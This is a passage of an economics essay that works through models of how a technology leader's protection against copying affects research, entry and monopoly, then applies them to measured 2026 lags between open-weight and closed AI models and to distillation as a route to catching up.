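A $10 million research project that leads to this improvement is worthwhile only when entry is expensive. The barrier is also worth more to a firm with a better product: raising the cost of entry from $1 million to $4 million adds $3 million to the firm's profit before the improvement and $7 million after it. This is partly because a better product also discourages entry, and keeping out one more rival matters more when there are few.

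The result applies only to the established firm's research. Grossmann and Steger find that growth may rise or fall, depending on how much others learn from the entrants that the barrier keeps out. In most of their analysis, the quality of entrants' products is fixed, so entrants cannot respond with better research as the follower does in the one-step example. When they let entrants do research too, their numerical results suggest that more effective barriers raise it. They also caution that protection and research might not reinforce each other under different assumptions about customer demand or the form of competition.

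Protection in this model makes it harder for new firms to enter the market but does not stop existing firms from copying. Grossmann and Steger represent stronger intellectual property rights by making entrants' products worse, and find that this leads the established firm to do more research and build higher barriers. This cannot be tested directly in the one-step example because the leader there does no research, but level firms work harder when a lead is cheaper to protect.

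The firm has no fixed budget in either model. An AI developer with a fixed budget might have to move people from research to security, so protection could reduce its research even if research and protection each made the other more valuable.

Grossmann and Steger point to South Korea, where large business groups did a great deal of research while regulations and lobbying kept rivals out. This shows that heavy research and barriers to rivals can exist together, but not that one encouraged the other. Broader evidence is less favourable. In *Barriers to Creative Destruction*, Baslandze reviews recent studies of individual firms and finds that as firms gain market share, they innovate less and rely more on political connections, unproductive patents and buying up competitors.

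This makes it unsafe to assume that a leader's spending on protection is a sign of more research to come. It doesn't quite refute Grossmann and Steger, because their result is about what a firm does when barriers become easier to build, and a firm that gains market share may cut its research for other reasons, such as the replacement effect.

### When several rivals could copy

The one-step example has a single follower. When there are several followers, each may hope that another will do the hard work of copying first. *Innovation Beyond Patents* (Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda, 2012) shows that this can make weak, expensive protection surprisingly profitable for an innovator.

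The model begins with one innovator and several identical imitators. Any firm that has the technology can pay once to protect it, for example by making the product hard to take apart and understand. An imitator must pay to copy the technology as long as every firm that has it protects it, but once one firm leaves it unprotected, everyone else can copy it for free.

Suppose a leader faces three imitators. The technology is worth $90 million to a firm that has it alone, $40 million to each of two firms, $22.5 million to each of three and $14.4 million to each of four. The interest rate is 5 percent, and copying a protected product costs $7.2 million. This protection is weak, because even the last imitator would profit from copying.

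If protection costs $10 million, the innovator buys it but the first imitator does not, because sharing the market with only the innovator for a while is worth just $8.5 million to that imitator. The other two imitators could therefore copy for free as soon as one had paid the $7.2 million. Each waits for another to go first, and on average more than 13 years pass before any of them does. The innovator's position is worth about $34.6 million after paying for protection, compared with $14.4 million without it.

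If protection costs only $5 million, the first imitator also finds it worth buying. The imitators therefore rush to be first, and the innovator loses its monopoly almost immediately. The innovator's position is worth at most $18 million after it has paid for protection, which is less than when protection costs more.

Making the technology harder to copy can also backfire. If protection costs $10 million and copying costs $20 million, one imitator can pay for both and share a market worth $40 million to each firm. Nobody else would then gain by copying. Imitators again rush in, and the innovator is left with at most $30 million. An earlier draft, *The dynamics of protection and imitation of innovations* (Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda, 2011), concludes that an innovator would never choose this intermediate level of protection. It would do better to make copying either cheap enough that imitators wait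 for each other or too expensive for anyone.

With more imitators, both patterns can occur in turn. *Keeping Secrets* (Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda, 2016), the published version, describes two waves of entry. Imitators in the first wave protect what they have copied. The remaining imitators then wait until one of them copies without protecting what it has copied, and the rest enter immediately.

The wait depends on how quickly firms discount future profits, so it need not be 13 years in AI, where a model can be out of date within one. If the positions had the same values but firms discounted future profits at 100 percent a year, because the technology would soon be obsolete, the average wait would be eight months. The innovator's position would still be worth $34.6 million.

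A bigger difficulty is that the model assumes identical imitators that do no research of their own, and a technology that never improves. A well-funded AI developer that could use a rival's methods better than anyone else would not wait for a smaller developer to copy those methods first. Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda also had no data on what protection costs in different industries, so they could not test the prediction.

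One part of the argument does carry over, namely that a leader's secrets are only as safe as the least careful firm that has them. If a follower copies the leader's model and then publishes its own for anyone to download, the leader's spending on protection no longer keeps the other followers out. Firms can also protect their knowledge by paying researchers enough to stay, and Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda obtain similar results in that case.

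### What a leader keeps secret

Secrecy has a drawback for the leader even when it is free. A rival that believes the leader has much lower costs will produce less, which raises the leader's profit. But to prove that its costs are low, the leader may have to reveal something the rival can use. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) studies a firm that has found a cheaper way to make a product and must decide how much of it to reveal and whether to patent it.

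Only the innovator knows how low its costs are. The follower sees what the innovator reveals, infers the size of the whole invention, and decides whether to copy the revealed part. If there is a patent, a follower that copies may have to pay damages. Suppose the old method costs $50 a unit, the most any customer would pay is $100, and a copying follower can expect to pay 10 percent of its revenue in damages. The innovator's best choice then depends on the size of the invention.

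| Innovator's new cost per unit | What it does | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|
| $44.60 to $50 | Patents the invention and reveals all of it | Keeps the old method |
| $27.25 to $44.60 | Patents the invention and reveals part of it | Copies what it can and risks damages |
| Below $27.25 | Does not patent, and keeps most of it secret | Uses the revealed part freely |

The innovator can safely reveal a small invention, because copying it would save the follower too little to justify the risk of damages. A medium invention is worth copying, so the innovator keeps part of it secret, and the damages work rather like a licence fee. For instance, an innovator with a production cost of $35 would reveal enough for the follower to produce at about $40.

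An innovator with a large invention earns most of its profit from its cost advantage, and damages matter less to it. Giving up the patent helps convince the follower that the invention is large, because a firm with a smaller one would need the damages. The innovator can therefore reveal less. If its cost is about $27, then with a patent it would have to reveal enough to bring the follower's cost down to about $37, but without one, only enough to bring it down to about $45.

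This pattern requires weak legal protection. If expected damages were more than a third of the follower's revenue, the innovator would patent even its largest inventions. With very strong protection, the innovator would reveal everything, because the follower wouldn't risk copying.

Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have been sending such a signal between 1913 and 1915, when it let journalists describe its new moving assembly line in detail. One series of articles became a 440-page book, but it still left out much of what a rival would have needed to make the system work. Ford could have had other reasons, such as publicity, so the case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

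The leader in the one-step example doesn't need to prove how far ahead it is, because both firms always know. Its protection costs money, whereas Anton and Yao's innovator gives up damages and some of its power to discourage the follower when it keeps secrets. In their model, the follower does no research, so it cannot replace what the innovator hides, and the two firms compete only once.

Unlike this innovator, AI developers can prove their strength without explaining how they built a model, by publishing test results or letting customers try it. That should allow them to keep more of their methods secret. But giving customers access to a model also exposes it to distillation, so the demonstration can help rivals copy it.

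## Does slowing imitation lead to monopoly?

Slowing imitation makes a lead last longer, but the lead becomes permanent only if the follower stops trying to catch up. In the one-step example in which the leader pays for protection, the follower never stops. If the leader blocks all copying, the average lead lengthens from 0.8 to 1.9 years, but the follower eventually catches up through its own research. About 7 percent of leads then last at least five years, and about 0.5 percent last at least ten.

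Once the firms are level, either is equally likely to take the next lead, so a firm whose rival has caught up may soon pull ahead again. With protection, a firm stays ahead or level for 4.8 years on average before its rival overtakes it, including these repeat leads, compared with 3.3 years without protection.

The follower never gives up because its first small amount of research costs almost nothing. Even when it can't copy at all, its position is worth about 2.8 times what a leader earns in a year, down from 4.8 times when the leader does nothing to stop copying. But training a competitive AI model takes a minimum number of chips and researchers, and a company that doesn't expect to recover that cost may leave the market.

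### When slower copying drives the follower out

The two-stage race described earlier has a minimum cost of this kind. The prize is $100 million, each firm pays $20 million a year for research, and the hazard rate is 0.5 a year in each stage. Once one firm makes the preliminary invention, the other quits.

Now suppose the trailing firm can also copy the preliminary invention, at an imitation rate of h a year, but only while it keeps its own research programme running. Fudenberg and colleagues did not include imitation in this race, but their formulas for the second stage still apply. Reaching that stage would give the trailing firm a position worth $28.6 million, so it stays in the race if

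(0.5 + h) × 28.6 > 20

This requires h to be above 0.2. While the trailing firm stays, the leader's position in millions of dollars is worth

[30 + (0.5 + h) × 28.6]/(1.05 + h)

The 30 is the leader's expected yearly gain from winning, minus its research costs. The other term in the square brackets accounts for the leader's position if its rival joined it in the second stage, which would still be worth $28.6 million.

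| Imitation rate h (per year) | Does the trailing firm stay? | Value of leader's position | Value of trailing firm's position | Average wait for the final discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $35.5 million | $11.1 million | 15 months |
| 0.5 | Yes | $37.8 million | $5.5 million | 16 months |
| 0.21 | Yes | $39.9 million | $0.2 million | 17 months |
| 0.19 | No | $54.5 million | 0 | 24 months |

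Cutting the imitation rate from 1 to 0.21 adds only $4.4 million to the value of the leader's position. Cutting it further, to 0.2, raises the value from $40 million to $54.5 million because the trailing firm leaves. A leader that weighed each small cut against its cost, as in the one-step example, could stop cutting too early and miss most of the benefit.

Protection that the leader builds in permanently has the strongest effect. Permanently cutting the rate of copying from 0.5 a year to just below 0.2 is worth $16.8 million to the leader. Protection that needs continual spending is less likely to drive the rival out. If the rival stayed anyway, the same cut would be worth only about $2.8 million a year, so the leader would eventually stop paying for it if it cost more than that. A rival that knew this would stay in the race.

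The result also depends on the assumption that a firm needs an active research programme to copy. If a firm could copy at a rate of 0.5 without one, it would close its programme and wait. Its position would then be worth $13.6 million instead of $5.5 million, and the leader could drive it out only by stopping all copying. An AI developer that trains on a rival's outputs still needs chips and engineers, though perhaps far fewer than for work at the frontier.

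A larger prize makes the follower harder to drive out. With a prize of $110 million, the leader has to cut the imitation rate below 0.1 to drive it out. If the prize is above $124 million, the follower stays even if it can't copy at all. Slower copying therefore creates this kind of monopoly only when the prize is too small for the follower to recover its costs through its own research.

Before either firm has made the preliminary invention, both gain from the prospect of a monopoly. With copying at 0.5, each firm's position is worth $1.6 million, but it is worth $6.9 million if the loser of the first stage will quit. Both firms gain because the loser's exit saves money, whereas in the one-step example the ability to protect a lead made both worse off. However, customers wait longer for the discovery, which takes three years on average instead of two years and four months.

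In a model co-written by Billette de Villemeur, the cost of imitation determines whether firms wait for one another to innovate or rush to be first, sometimes with the winner taking the whole market. When demand grows slowly and steadily and firms would otherwise copy more than is good for society, the model supports making imitation expensive enough to cause such a rush.

### When the gap is too wide to close

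A wide gap discourages a follower that must catch up one step at a time, and slower copying makes wide gaps more common. A large lead may also be easier to protect than a small one. A developer that is far enough ahead can sell an older model and keep its best one for internal use, where outsiders can't query it. The next table returns to the earlier example with a maximum gap of two steps. In its middle column, the follower can copy at a rate of 0.5 when it is one step behind but not when it is two steps behind. Profits are in units of what a leader one step ahead earns in a year.

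| | Copying at either gap | Copying only when one step behind | No copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research rate of a leader one step ahead | 1.13 | 2.02 | 2.35 |
| Research rate of a follower two steps behind | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Share of time two steps apart | 50% | 78% | 84% |
| Average time to draw level from two steps behind | 3.5 years | 6.3 years | 8.8 years |
| What staying in the race is worth per year to a follower two steps behind | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
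| Steps the best technology advances per year | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

When a larger lead brings stronger protection from copying, the leader works much harder to gain the second step because that step makes its position safe. The follower also works harder, because it can't copy from two steps behind but could start again if it closed one step.

None of these leads is permanent, because the example has no minimum research cost. The fifth row gives a rough idea of the effect of adding one. If keeping a research programme open cost 0.1 a year, that would be less than the 0.17 that staying is worth to a follower that can always copy, but more than the 0.09 it is worth when protection strengthens with the lead. In the second case, the follower would probably quit once it fell two steps behind. The estimate is rough because the prospect of driving the follower out would also change how hard both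 firms worked earlier.

### Should larger leads get more protection?

Aghion and colleagues suggested that governments should protect firms with large leads less than firms with small ones, because this would bring more industries back to level competition. In *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012) let the imitation rate depend on the size of the lead and found, to the contrary, that growth is faster when larger leads get more protection.

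Their simplest version has a maximum gap of two steps. Research closes one step at a time, while copying closes the whole gap. Each unit of research costs the same, however much a firm does. To illustrate it, suppose a firm earns 1.6 a year when two steps ahead, 1.2 when one step ahead, 0.6 when level, 0.3 when one step behind and nothing when two steps behind. With an interest rate of 5 percent and a cost of 1 for each unit of research, their formulas give these yearly research rates:

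| | No copying | Copying at 0.1 at either gap | Copying at 0.1 only when one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower two steps behind | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Follower one step behind | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Each level firm | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Leader one step ahead | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Steps the best technology advances per year | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

If followers can copy leaders whatever the gap between them, all firms do less research. If the government then fully protects two-step leads but leaves one-step leads exposed, every firm does more research, including the followers. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this a trickle-down effect. A safe two-step lead is valuable to the firm that has it, and the chance of gaining one is valuable to firms one step short of it or further back. Leaving one-step leads exposed also gives leaders that can still be copied an extra reason to get two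 steps ahead.

The full model lets gaps grow without limit, and a follower's own success closes the whole gap. Each step cuts costs by a factor of 1.05. With full protection, the economy grows by 1.86 percent a year, and firms are level in 24 percent of industries. Giving larger leads more protection, with the levels set to benefit consumers most, raises growth to 2.04 percent. After 50 years, the economy would be about 9 percent larger as a result. This policy also uses fewer research workers, because more of them work where a success advances the best technology.

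Allowing the same amount of copying at every gap reduces growth in the full model. This fits the exceptions that Aghion and colleagues found, because the model's two firms sell identical products and the steps are small. Acemoglu and Akcigit also tried versions in which followers catch up gradually. More protection for larger leads was still best for consumers, although it did not always raise growth.

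The ranking is different in the earlier example of a developer that keeps its best model for internal use, where growth is fastest when the follower can copy whether the leader is one or two steps ahead. Without copying, the firms spend about 80 percent of their time two steps apart, where the leader can go no further and stops doing research. The case for protecting large leads is therefore weaker when leaders spend most of their time unable to extend them. That case also assumes that a government sets the rates of copying with consumers in mind, whereas a leader that buys its own protection has no reason to leave its small leads open to copying.

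Even full protection for large leads doesn't create a permanent monopoly in this model, as long as followers keep doing research. Leaders also slow down as they pull ahead, because each step adds less profit than the last. With steps of 1.05, the first step raises a leader's profit by 4.8 percent of sales and the twentieth by 1.9 percent. This slowdown limits how wide the gap becomes, but it helps a follower only if the follower is still doing research.

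### Leaders that innovate because others threaten them

A leader may do more research when rivals are close behind, so removing the threat can let it keep its lead without doing research. Kiedaisch (2015), in *Intellectual Property Rights in a Quality-Ladder Model with Persistent Leadership*, studies a leader that stays ahead by doing enough research to make entry unprofitable. Any newcomer can work on the next improvement, but research becomes more expensive for everyone as the industry does more of it.

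Suppose an improvement is worth $50 million to a newcomer, so a 1 percent chance of making it is worth $500,000. Buying that chance costs $50,000 times the industry's total chance of success per year, in percentage points. Once total research gives a 10 percent chance a year, the newcomer would pay $500,000 and gain nothing by joining. The leader does all of this research because it would lose more by being overtaken than a newcomer would gain. If faster copying reduced the value of an improvement to $30 million, the leader could keep newcomers out with only enough research for a 6 percent chance a year. In this case, slowing imitation produces both a lasting leader and faster innovation.

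The result changes if newcomers must first pay to learn the current technology, for example because the leader keeps it secret. The leader can then keep them out without doing any research, so innovation stops if the leader is fully protected against imitation. If the leader sometimes loses its protection, rivals catch up and the firms compete for the next lead, so growth is fastest with some imitation. Kiedaisch's model simplifies research costs, and a real leader would probably still do some research to sell more to its existing customers.

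This is the clearest route to a harmful monopoly in these models, and it requires both secrecy and protection from copying. Whether AI fits this case depends on how much a newcomer must spend before it can work on the next improvement. Published methods and freely downloadable models lower that cost, while larger training runs raise it.

Kiedaisch disagrees with Acemoglu and Akcigit about whether small leads should get less protection than large ones. Kiedaisch finds that when anyone can enter at the frontier, weakening protection for small leads always slows growth, because newcomers start with a small lead and would gain less from entering. Acemoglu and Akcigit's model has no newcomers, so it omits this effect.

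Some evidence supports the idea that threats make leaders work harder. Kiedaisch cites a 2014 study of German manufacturers by Czarnitzki, Etro and Kraft, which found that leaders invest more in research when pressure from possible entrants increases. That evidence is about entry, however, and a rival that copies may not have the same effect.

### Several leaders, large customers and antitrust

With several leaders, a follower can copy whichever is easiest to copy, and each leader would like the others to pay for protection. Suppose two firms in the two-stage race have made the preliminary invention and a third is behind. If the third firm caught up, each firm's position would be worth only $19.4 million, so the third firm stays in the race only if it can copy at a total rate above 0.53 a year.

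If each leader's work leaks at a rate of 0.4, the total is 0.8 and the third firm stays. Each leader's position is then worth $23.5 million, compared with $28.6 million if the third firm left. Either leader could drive the third firm out by itself by permanently cutting its own leak rate to less than 0.13. If this cost $8 million, neither would do it, because each would gain only $5.1 million from the third firm's exit, even though their combined gain of $10.2 million would exceed the cost.

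If slowing imitation cost $4 million, each leader would pay only if the other did not. When they decide at the same time without coordinating, each pays about 22 percent of the time, and in about 62 percent of cases neither does. The leaders could agree to share the cost, but Acemoglu and Akcigit note that collusion is harder when there are many firms and possible entrants. If they succeeded, there would still be two leaders rather than a monopoly.

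Customers that want a second supplier can keep a follower in the race by paying it. In the case with one leader, if the leader has cut the imitation rate to 0.1, the trailing firm's research brings an expected gain of $17.1 million a year and costs $20 million, so the firm would quit. If customers promised it $3 million a year until it caught up, it would stay, and the average wait for the discovery would fall from 24 months to about 17. Like the leaders, though, each customer would prefer another to pay. A government or a very large customer is more likely to find the payment worthwhile on its own.

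Antitrust authorities can raise the imitation rate directly. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to share secret information about its operating system with other software companies. This weakened the protection of a firm with a large lead, which is the opposite of what Acemoglu and Akcigit recommend.

Acemoglu and Akcigit also looked at research spending after the US Department of Justice began its case against Microsoft in May 1998. Microsoft's spending fell relative to the industry average, and so did spending at ten other leading software and technology firms, even though they might have expected to benefit from the case. One possible explanation is that a dominant position had become less valuable to all the firms that hoped to reach one. Acemoglu and Akcigit acknowledge that smaller firms may instead have increased their spending, or that the cause may have been unrelated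 to the case.

### Has slower imitation protected leaders in the United States?

The broadest evidence on the effects of slower copying covers the whole US economy. *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory* (Akcigit and Ates, 2021) reviews ten trends since about 1980. Large firms have gained market share, profits and price margins have risen, and workers receive a smaller share of output. Fewer new firms start up, and the productivity gap between the best firms and the rest has widened. Akcigit and Ates suggest that a decline in knowledge diffusion, the flow of knowledge from leading firms to followers, could explain much of this.

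Akcigit and Ates (2019), in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, tested the idea with a step-by-step model that also includes new firms. They chose the model's settings to match the US economy before 1980, then changed four of them over 30 years. Corporate tax fell from 30 to 20 percent and research subsidies rose from 5 to 20 percent, as in the data. They had no direct measurements of the other two, the cost of entry and the rate of diffusion, so they chose the changes that best reproduced the trends in new firms, young firms' employment, profits and price margins.

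The model fit best when entry costs rose by 60 percent and the diffusion rate fell by 60 percent, from 2.78 to 1.09 percent a year. If diffusion were the only way to catch up, a follower would wait an average of 36 years at the first rate and 92 years at the second. Akcigit and Ates then held each setting at its 1980 level in turn and measured how much of each trend disappeared. Without the fall in diffusion, 84 percent of the model's rise in price margins disappeared, along with 79 percent of the rise in profits and 51 percent of the fall in new firms. The other three changes rarely accounted for more than 10 percent of a trend.

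These percentages are shares of the change in the model, which is sometimes much smaller than the actual change. The next table compares the two changes for trends that Akcigit and Ates did not use to choose the model's settings.

| 1980 to 2010 | Change in the data | Change in the model | Share of the model's change due to slower diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of output | −8% | −5% | 79% |
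| Market concentration | +5% | +1% | 96% |
| Movement of jobs between firms | −7% | −9% | 49% |
| Variation in firms' growth rates | −8% | −11% | 136% |
| Productivity gap between leaders and followers | +25% | +8% | 84% |

A share can exceed 100 percent because other changes had the opposite effect. Slower diffusion explains nearly all of the rise in concentration in the model, but the model produces only about a fifth of the actual rise, partly because an industry in the model can have only two levels of concentration. The productivity gap in the model is also hard to compare with the data, which cover manufacturing in many rich countries, while the model represents only the United States.

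A more basic weakness is that Akcigit and Ates inferred the fall in diffusion from the trends they wanted to explain. Their best argument is that when they changed one setting in their model at a time, only slower diffusion moved all the main trends in the right direction. *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (Akcigit and Ates, 2023) is the final version of the study. *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (Akcigit, Ates and Chikis, 2023) again attributes the trends to weaker diffusion.

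Patents provide some separate evidence. Akcigit and Ates, in *Slowing Business Dynamism and Productivity Growth in the United States*, found that the 1 percent of innovating firms with the most patents registered about 35 percent of new patents in the early 1980s and almost 50 percent three decades later. The firms with the largest collections also increased their share of traded patents bought from 30 to 55 percent. Since about 2000, firms have cited their own earlier patents more often, which may mean they are protecting existing technology from competitors instead of exploring new areas. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, large firms can also buy promising patents and leave the technology undeveloped.

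Industries where the largest firms gained a greater share of patents also tended to become more concentrated and more profitable, but the gain in patent share explains only about 1 to 6 percent of the differences between industries. The pattern also doesn't show whether patents led to concentration and profits or the reverse, and firms that were already better at research would have both more patents and more customers.

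Akcigit and Ates describe a 2020 study in which inventors who moved to large established firms earned more than similar inventors who joined young firms, but applied for fewer patents and received fewer citations from other inventors. Established firms may therefore be paying partly to keep talent away from rivals. If AI developers do the same, high pay for researchers could slow imitation without producing more research.

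Other economists explain the trends without any deliberate protection. Some argue that a few "superstar" firms have become much more productive and won customers through stronger competition. Others point to slower workforce growth, or to software and data that only large firms can use well. Liu, Mian and Sufi emphasize low interest rates, but in Akcigit and Ates's model, lower rates reduce the profit share and increase the number of new firms, contrary to the data. That counts against low interest rates as the main cause only if the model is broadly right.

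Some of the trends are in dispute. In an earlier draft of their review, Akcigit and Ates (2019) note that the rise in price margins may depend on which business expenses economists count, and that a study of the Netherlands found no widening productivity gap. However, *Mind the Knowledge Gap!* (Delli Gatti, Terranova and Turco, 2023) reproduced most of the ten trends with a very different model, which simulates many individual firms that innovate or imitate. It also attributes the trends to a growing knowledge gap, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the step-by-step model.

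The trends also fall well short of monopoly in most industries. In Akcigit and Ates's model, followers do less research after diffusion slows but don't stop, and leaders put in less effort because they face less pressure. Growth can rise at first, because firms that are level with their rivals work harder when a lead becomes more valuable. It falls later, as more industries have a leader far ahead of its rivals. Faster innovation in the first few years after a leader tightens its protection is therefore weak evidence that the protection will help in the long run.

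## How fast do AI followers catch up, and can leaders slow them?

In most tests in 2026, the best open-weight AI models were four to eight months behind the best closed American models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, including the numbers that training produced, while customers of a closed model can only send it queries. Many leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps heavily with the gap between Chinese and American ones. A lag of four to eight months corresponds very roughly to a catch-up rate of 12 to 25 percent a month, and copying may account for more than half of that. American leaders are making copying harder, but there is still little evidence that this slows their rivals.

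### The measured lags

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, it finds the date when closed models first reached the best open-weight model's score. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight models*, a running list of Epoch AI's findings, includes separate estimates for particular skills.

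The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solved half the tasks of a certain difficulty, a model 400 points higher would solve about 91 percent of them. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Its ability to find and exploit software flaws was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

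| Date of result | Follower | Ability tested | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best open-weight models | Overall | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Overall | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months | CAISI |
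| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The table doesn't show a clear trend, because the estimated lag depends as much on the choice of test as on the date. In spring 2026, CAISI's estimate of the overall lag was twice Epoch AI's. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, but 4 to 6 months on those with public ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to general ability.

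CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern. On school mathematics competitions, it scored within about three points of the best American models, though nearly all models answer almost every question on those tests correctly. On an unpublished CAISI test that involves rewriting a program in another language, GLM-5.2 passed 42 percent of the checks, compared with 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78 percent for GPT-5.5. Its developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had rated its coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

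The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, are just as uneven. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that K3 ranks above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of software that users see. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest leading models at cyber tasks. Chris McGuire, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, interpreted that assessment as showing a lag closer to six months.

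Followers can catch up faster in a single skill. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was so good at exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. An American developer found that a Zhipu model matched Mythos Preview at building complete exploits five months later, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China. The committees concluded that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's broader cyber index still put the lag at six to seven months in October. The findings may differ mainly because exploit-building is only one part of cyber ability.

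### From a lag to a catch-up rate

The economic models take a catch-up rate as an input. If the lag is the average time a follower takes to match what the leader has today, the rate is one divided by the lag. A four-month lag gives a rate of 25 percent a month, a six-month lag about 17 percent, and an eight-month lag 12.5 percent.

These figures may be too high for a leader that stands still, the simplest case in the economic models. A follower that stays six months behind advances as fast as the leader, but with help from the newer AI models and ideas the leader keeps releasing. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less to copy. In Gan's scenario, where a six-month lag takes twelve months to close, the rate is only about 8 percent.

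The measurements also compare groups of developers, so the American lead can stay at six months while first place passes from one American company to another, and the company in second place may be only weeks behind. The lag of open-weight models also depends on who chooses to publish. If the best Chinese developer stopped releasing its parameters, the measured open-weight lag would grow even if its research continued as before. All these tests leave out models that leaders have not released.

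### Research, rebuilt ideas and distillation

Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines why Chinese developers did not fall far behind even though Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho considers three ways a developer with less computing power can keep up: making better discoveries of its own, rebuilding the leader's ideas, or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Each narrows the gap only if it benefits the follower more than the leader.

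Followers' own research probably doesn't explain how they catch up. A shortage of computing power does push developers to find more efficient methods, and DeepSeek has invented several. A company with smaller training runs also loses less when a risky method fails. But developers spend most of their computing power on experiments, and richer companies can run more of them. Some inventions also save more computing power in larger training runs. Richer companies can outbid others for staff, too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs.

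Rebuilding an idea takes fewer resources than discovering it, partly because a rival's success shows that it is possible. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, in some cases with several times less computing power. A follower still has to work out the details and train a model. Training alone might take three months, and the leader makes further progress in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they are evidently paying to develop their methods.

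Ideas also flow from followers to leaders. Leaders read the papers of open-weight developers, and researchers move between richer and poorer organisations in both directions. Economic models with an imitation rate usually let knowledge flow only from leader to follower, so the right value of h for rebuilt ideas is lower than the amount of copying alone would suggest.

Distillation helps the follower more clearly. Ho guesses, in what he calls a weak guess, that it can reduce the computing power needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training data. Distillation was only part of its method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. When developers trained smaller models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the savings ranged from several-fold on a science test to a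 hundredfold or more on a mathematics test, so it is risky to judge distillation by any one score.

Distillation doesn't take much data, either. About 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. DeepSeek-R1 answered 72 percent of the science questions correctly, while a copy with 32 billion parameters answered 62 percent and one with 1.5 billion answered 34 percent.

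These estimates allow a rough calculation of h, which is not in Ho's essay. Suppose a model's ability depends on computing power and the efficiency of its use, and that the leader multiplies the product of the two by the same factor every year. Equal multiples then take equal lengths of time to gain. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and distillation saves it a factor of s, the share of the lag that disappears is

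ln s / ln 10

A fourfold saving removes 60 percent. A measured lag of six months implies a total catch-up rate of 17 percent a month, and the next table shows how much of that rate comes from distillation.

| Computing power saved by distillation | Share of the lag removed | Lag without distillation | Imitation rate h (per month) | Follower's own rate (per month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30% | 9 months | 5% | 12% |
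| 4 times | 60% | 15 months | 10% | 7% |
| 6 times | 78% | 27 months | 13% | 4% |

"Several-fold" could describe almost any of these rows, so h might be anywhere from 5 to 13 percent a month. The calculation leaves out rebuilt ideas and assumes that only computing power holds the follower back and that the follower wouldn't do more research if it lost distillation. Ten percent a month is 1.2 in yearly terms, close to the rate at which growth peaked in the earlier worked example, but the match means little because that example used invented profits and research costs.

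Ho doubts that all three routes together fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage, though he doesn't rule it out. He thinks the lag has stayed steady because the overall gap in computing power hasn't changed much either. He expects that gap to widen over the next few years as American companies build larger data centres and export controls limit Chinese ones.

### Why long tasks are harder to copy

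A model that learns from another's outputs sees only situations that the other model got itself into. When it makes a mistake of its own, it reaches a situation for which it has no examples, and further mistakes become more likely. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* puts this in a formula. If a copy departs from the original's path with probability ε at each step, its chance of departing at least once in T steps is

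1 − (1 − ε)^T

If the copy has a 1 percent chance of going off course at each step, it does so in about 10 percent of 10-step tasks, 63 percent of 100-step tasks and 99 percent of 500-step tasks. The leader's model also makes mistakes, but it practised recovering from them during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Copying the model's answers does not transfer this skill.

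This limits distillation most in agentic work, where a model carries out a long series of actions such as writing and testing software. A follower can still do its own reinforcement learning after copying what it can, but that requires practice tasks and computing power. Ho makes the same point about reasoning.

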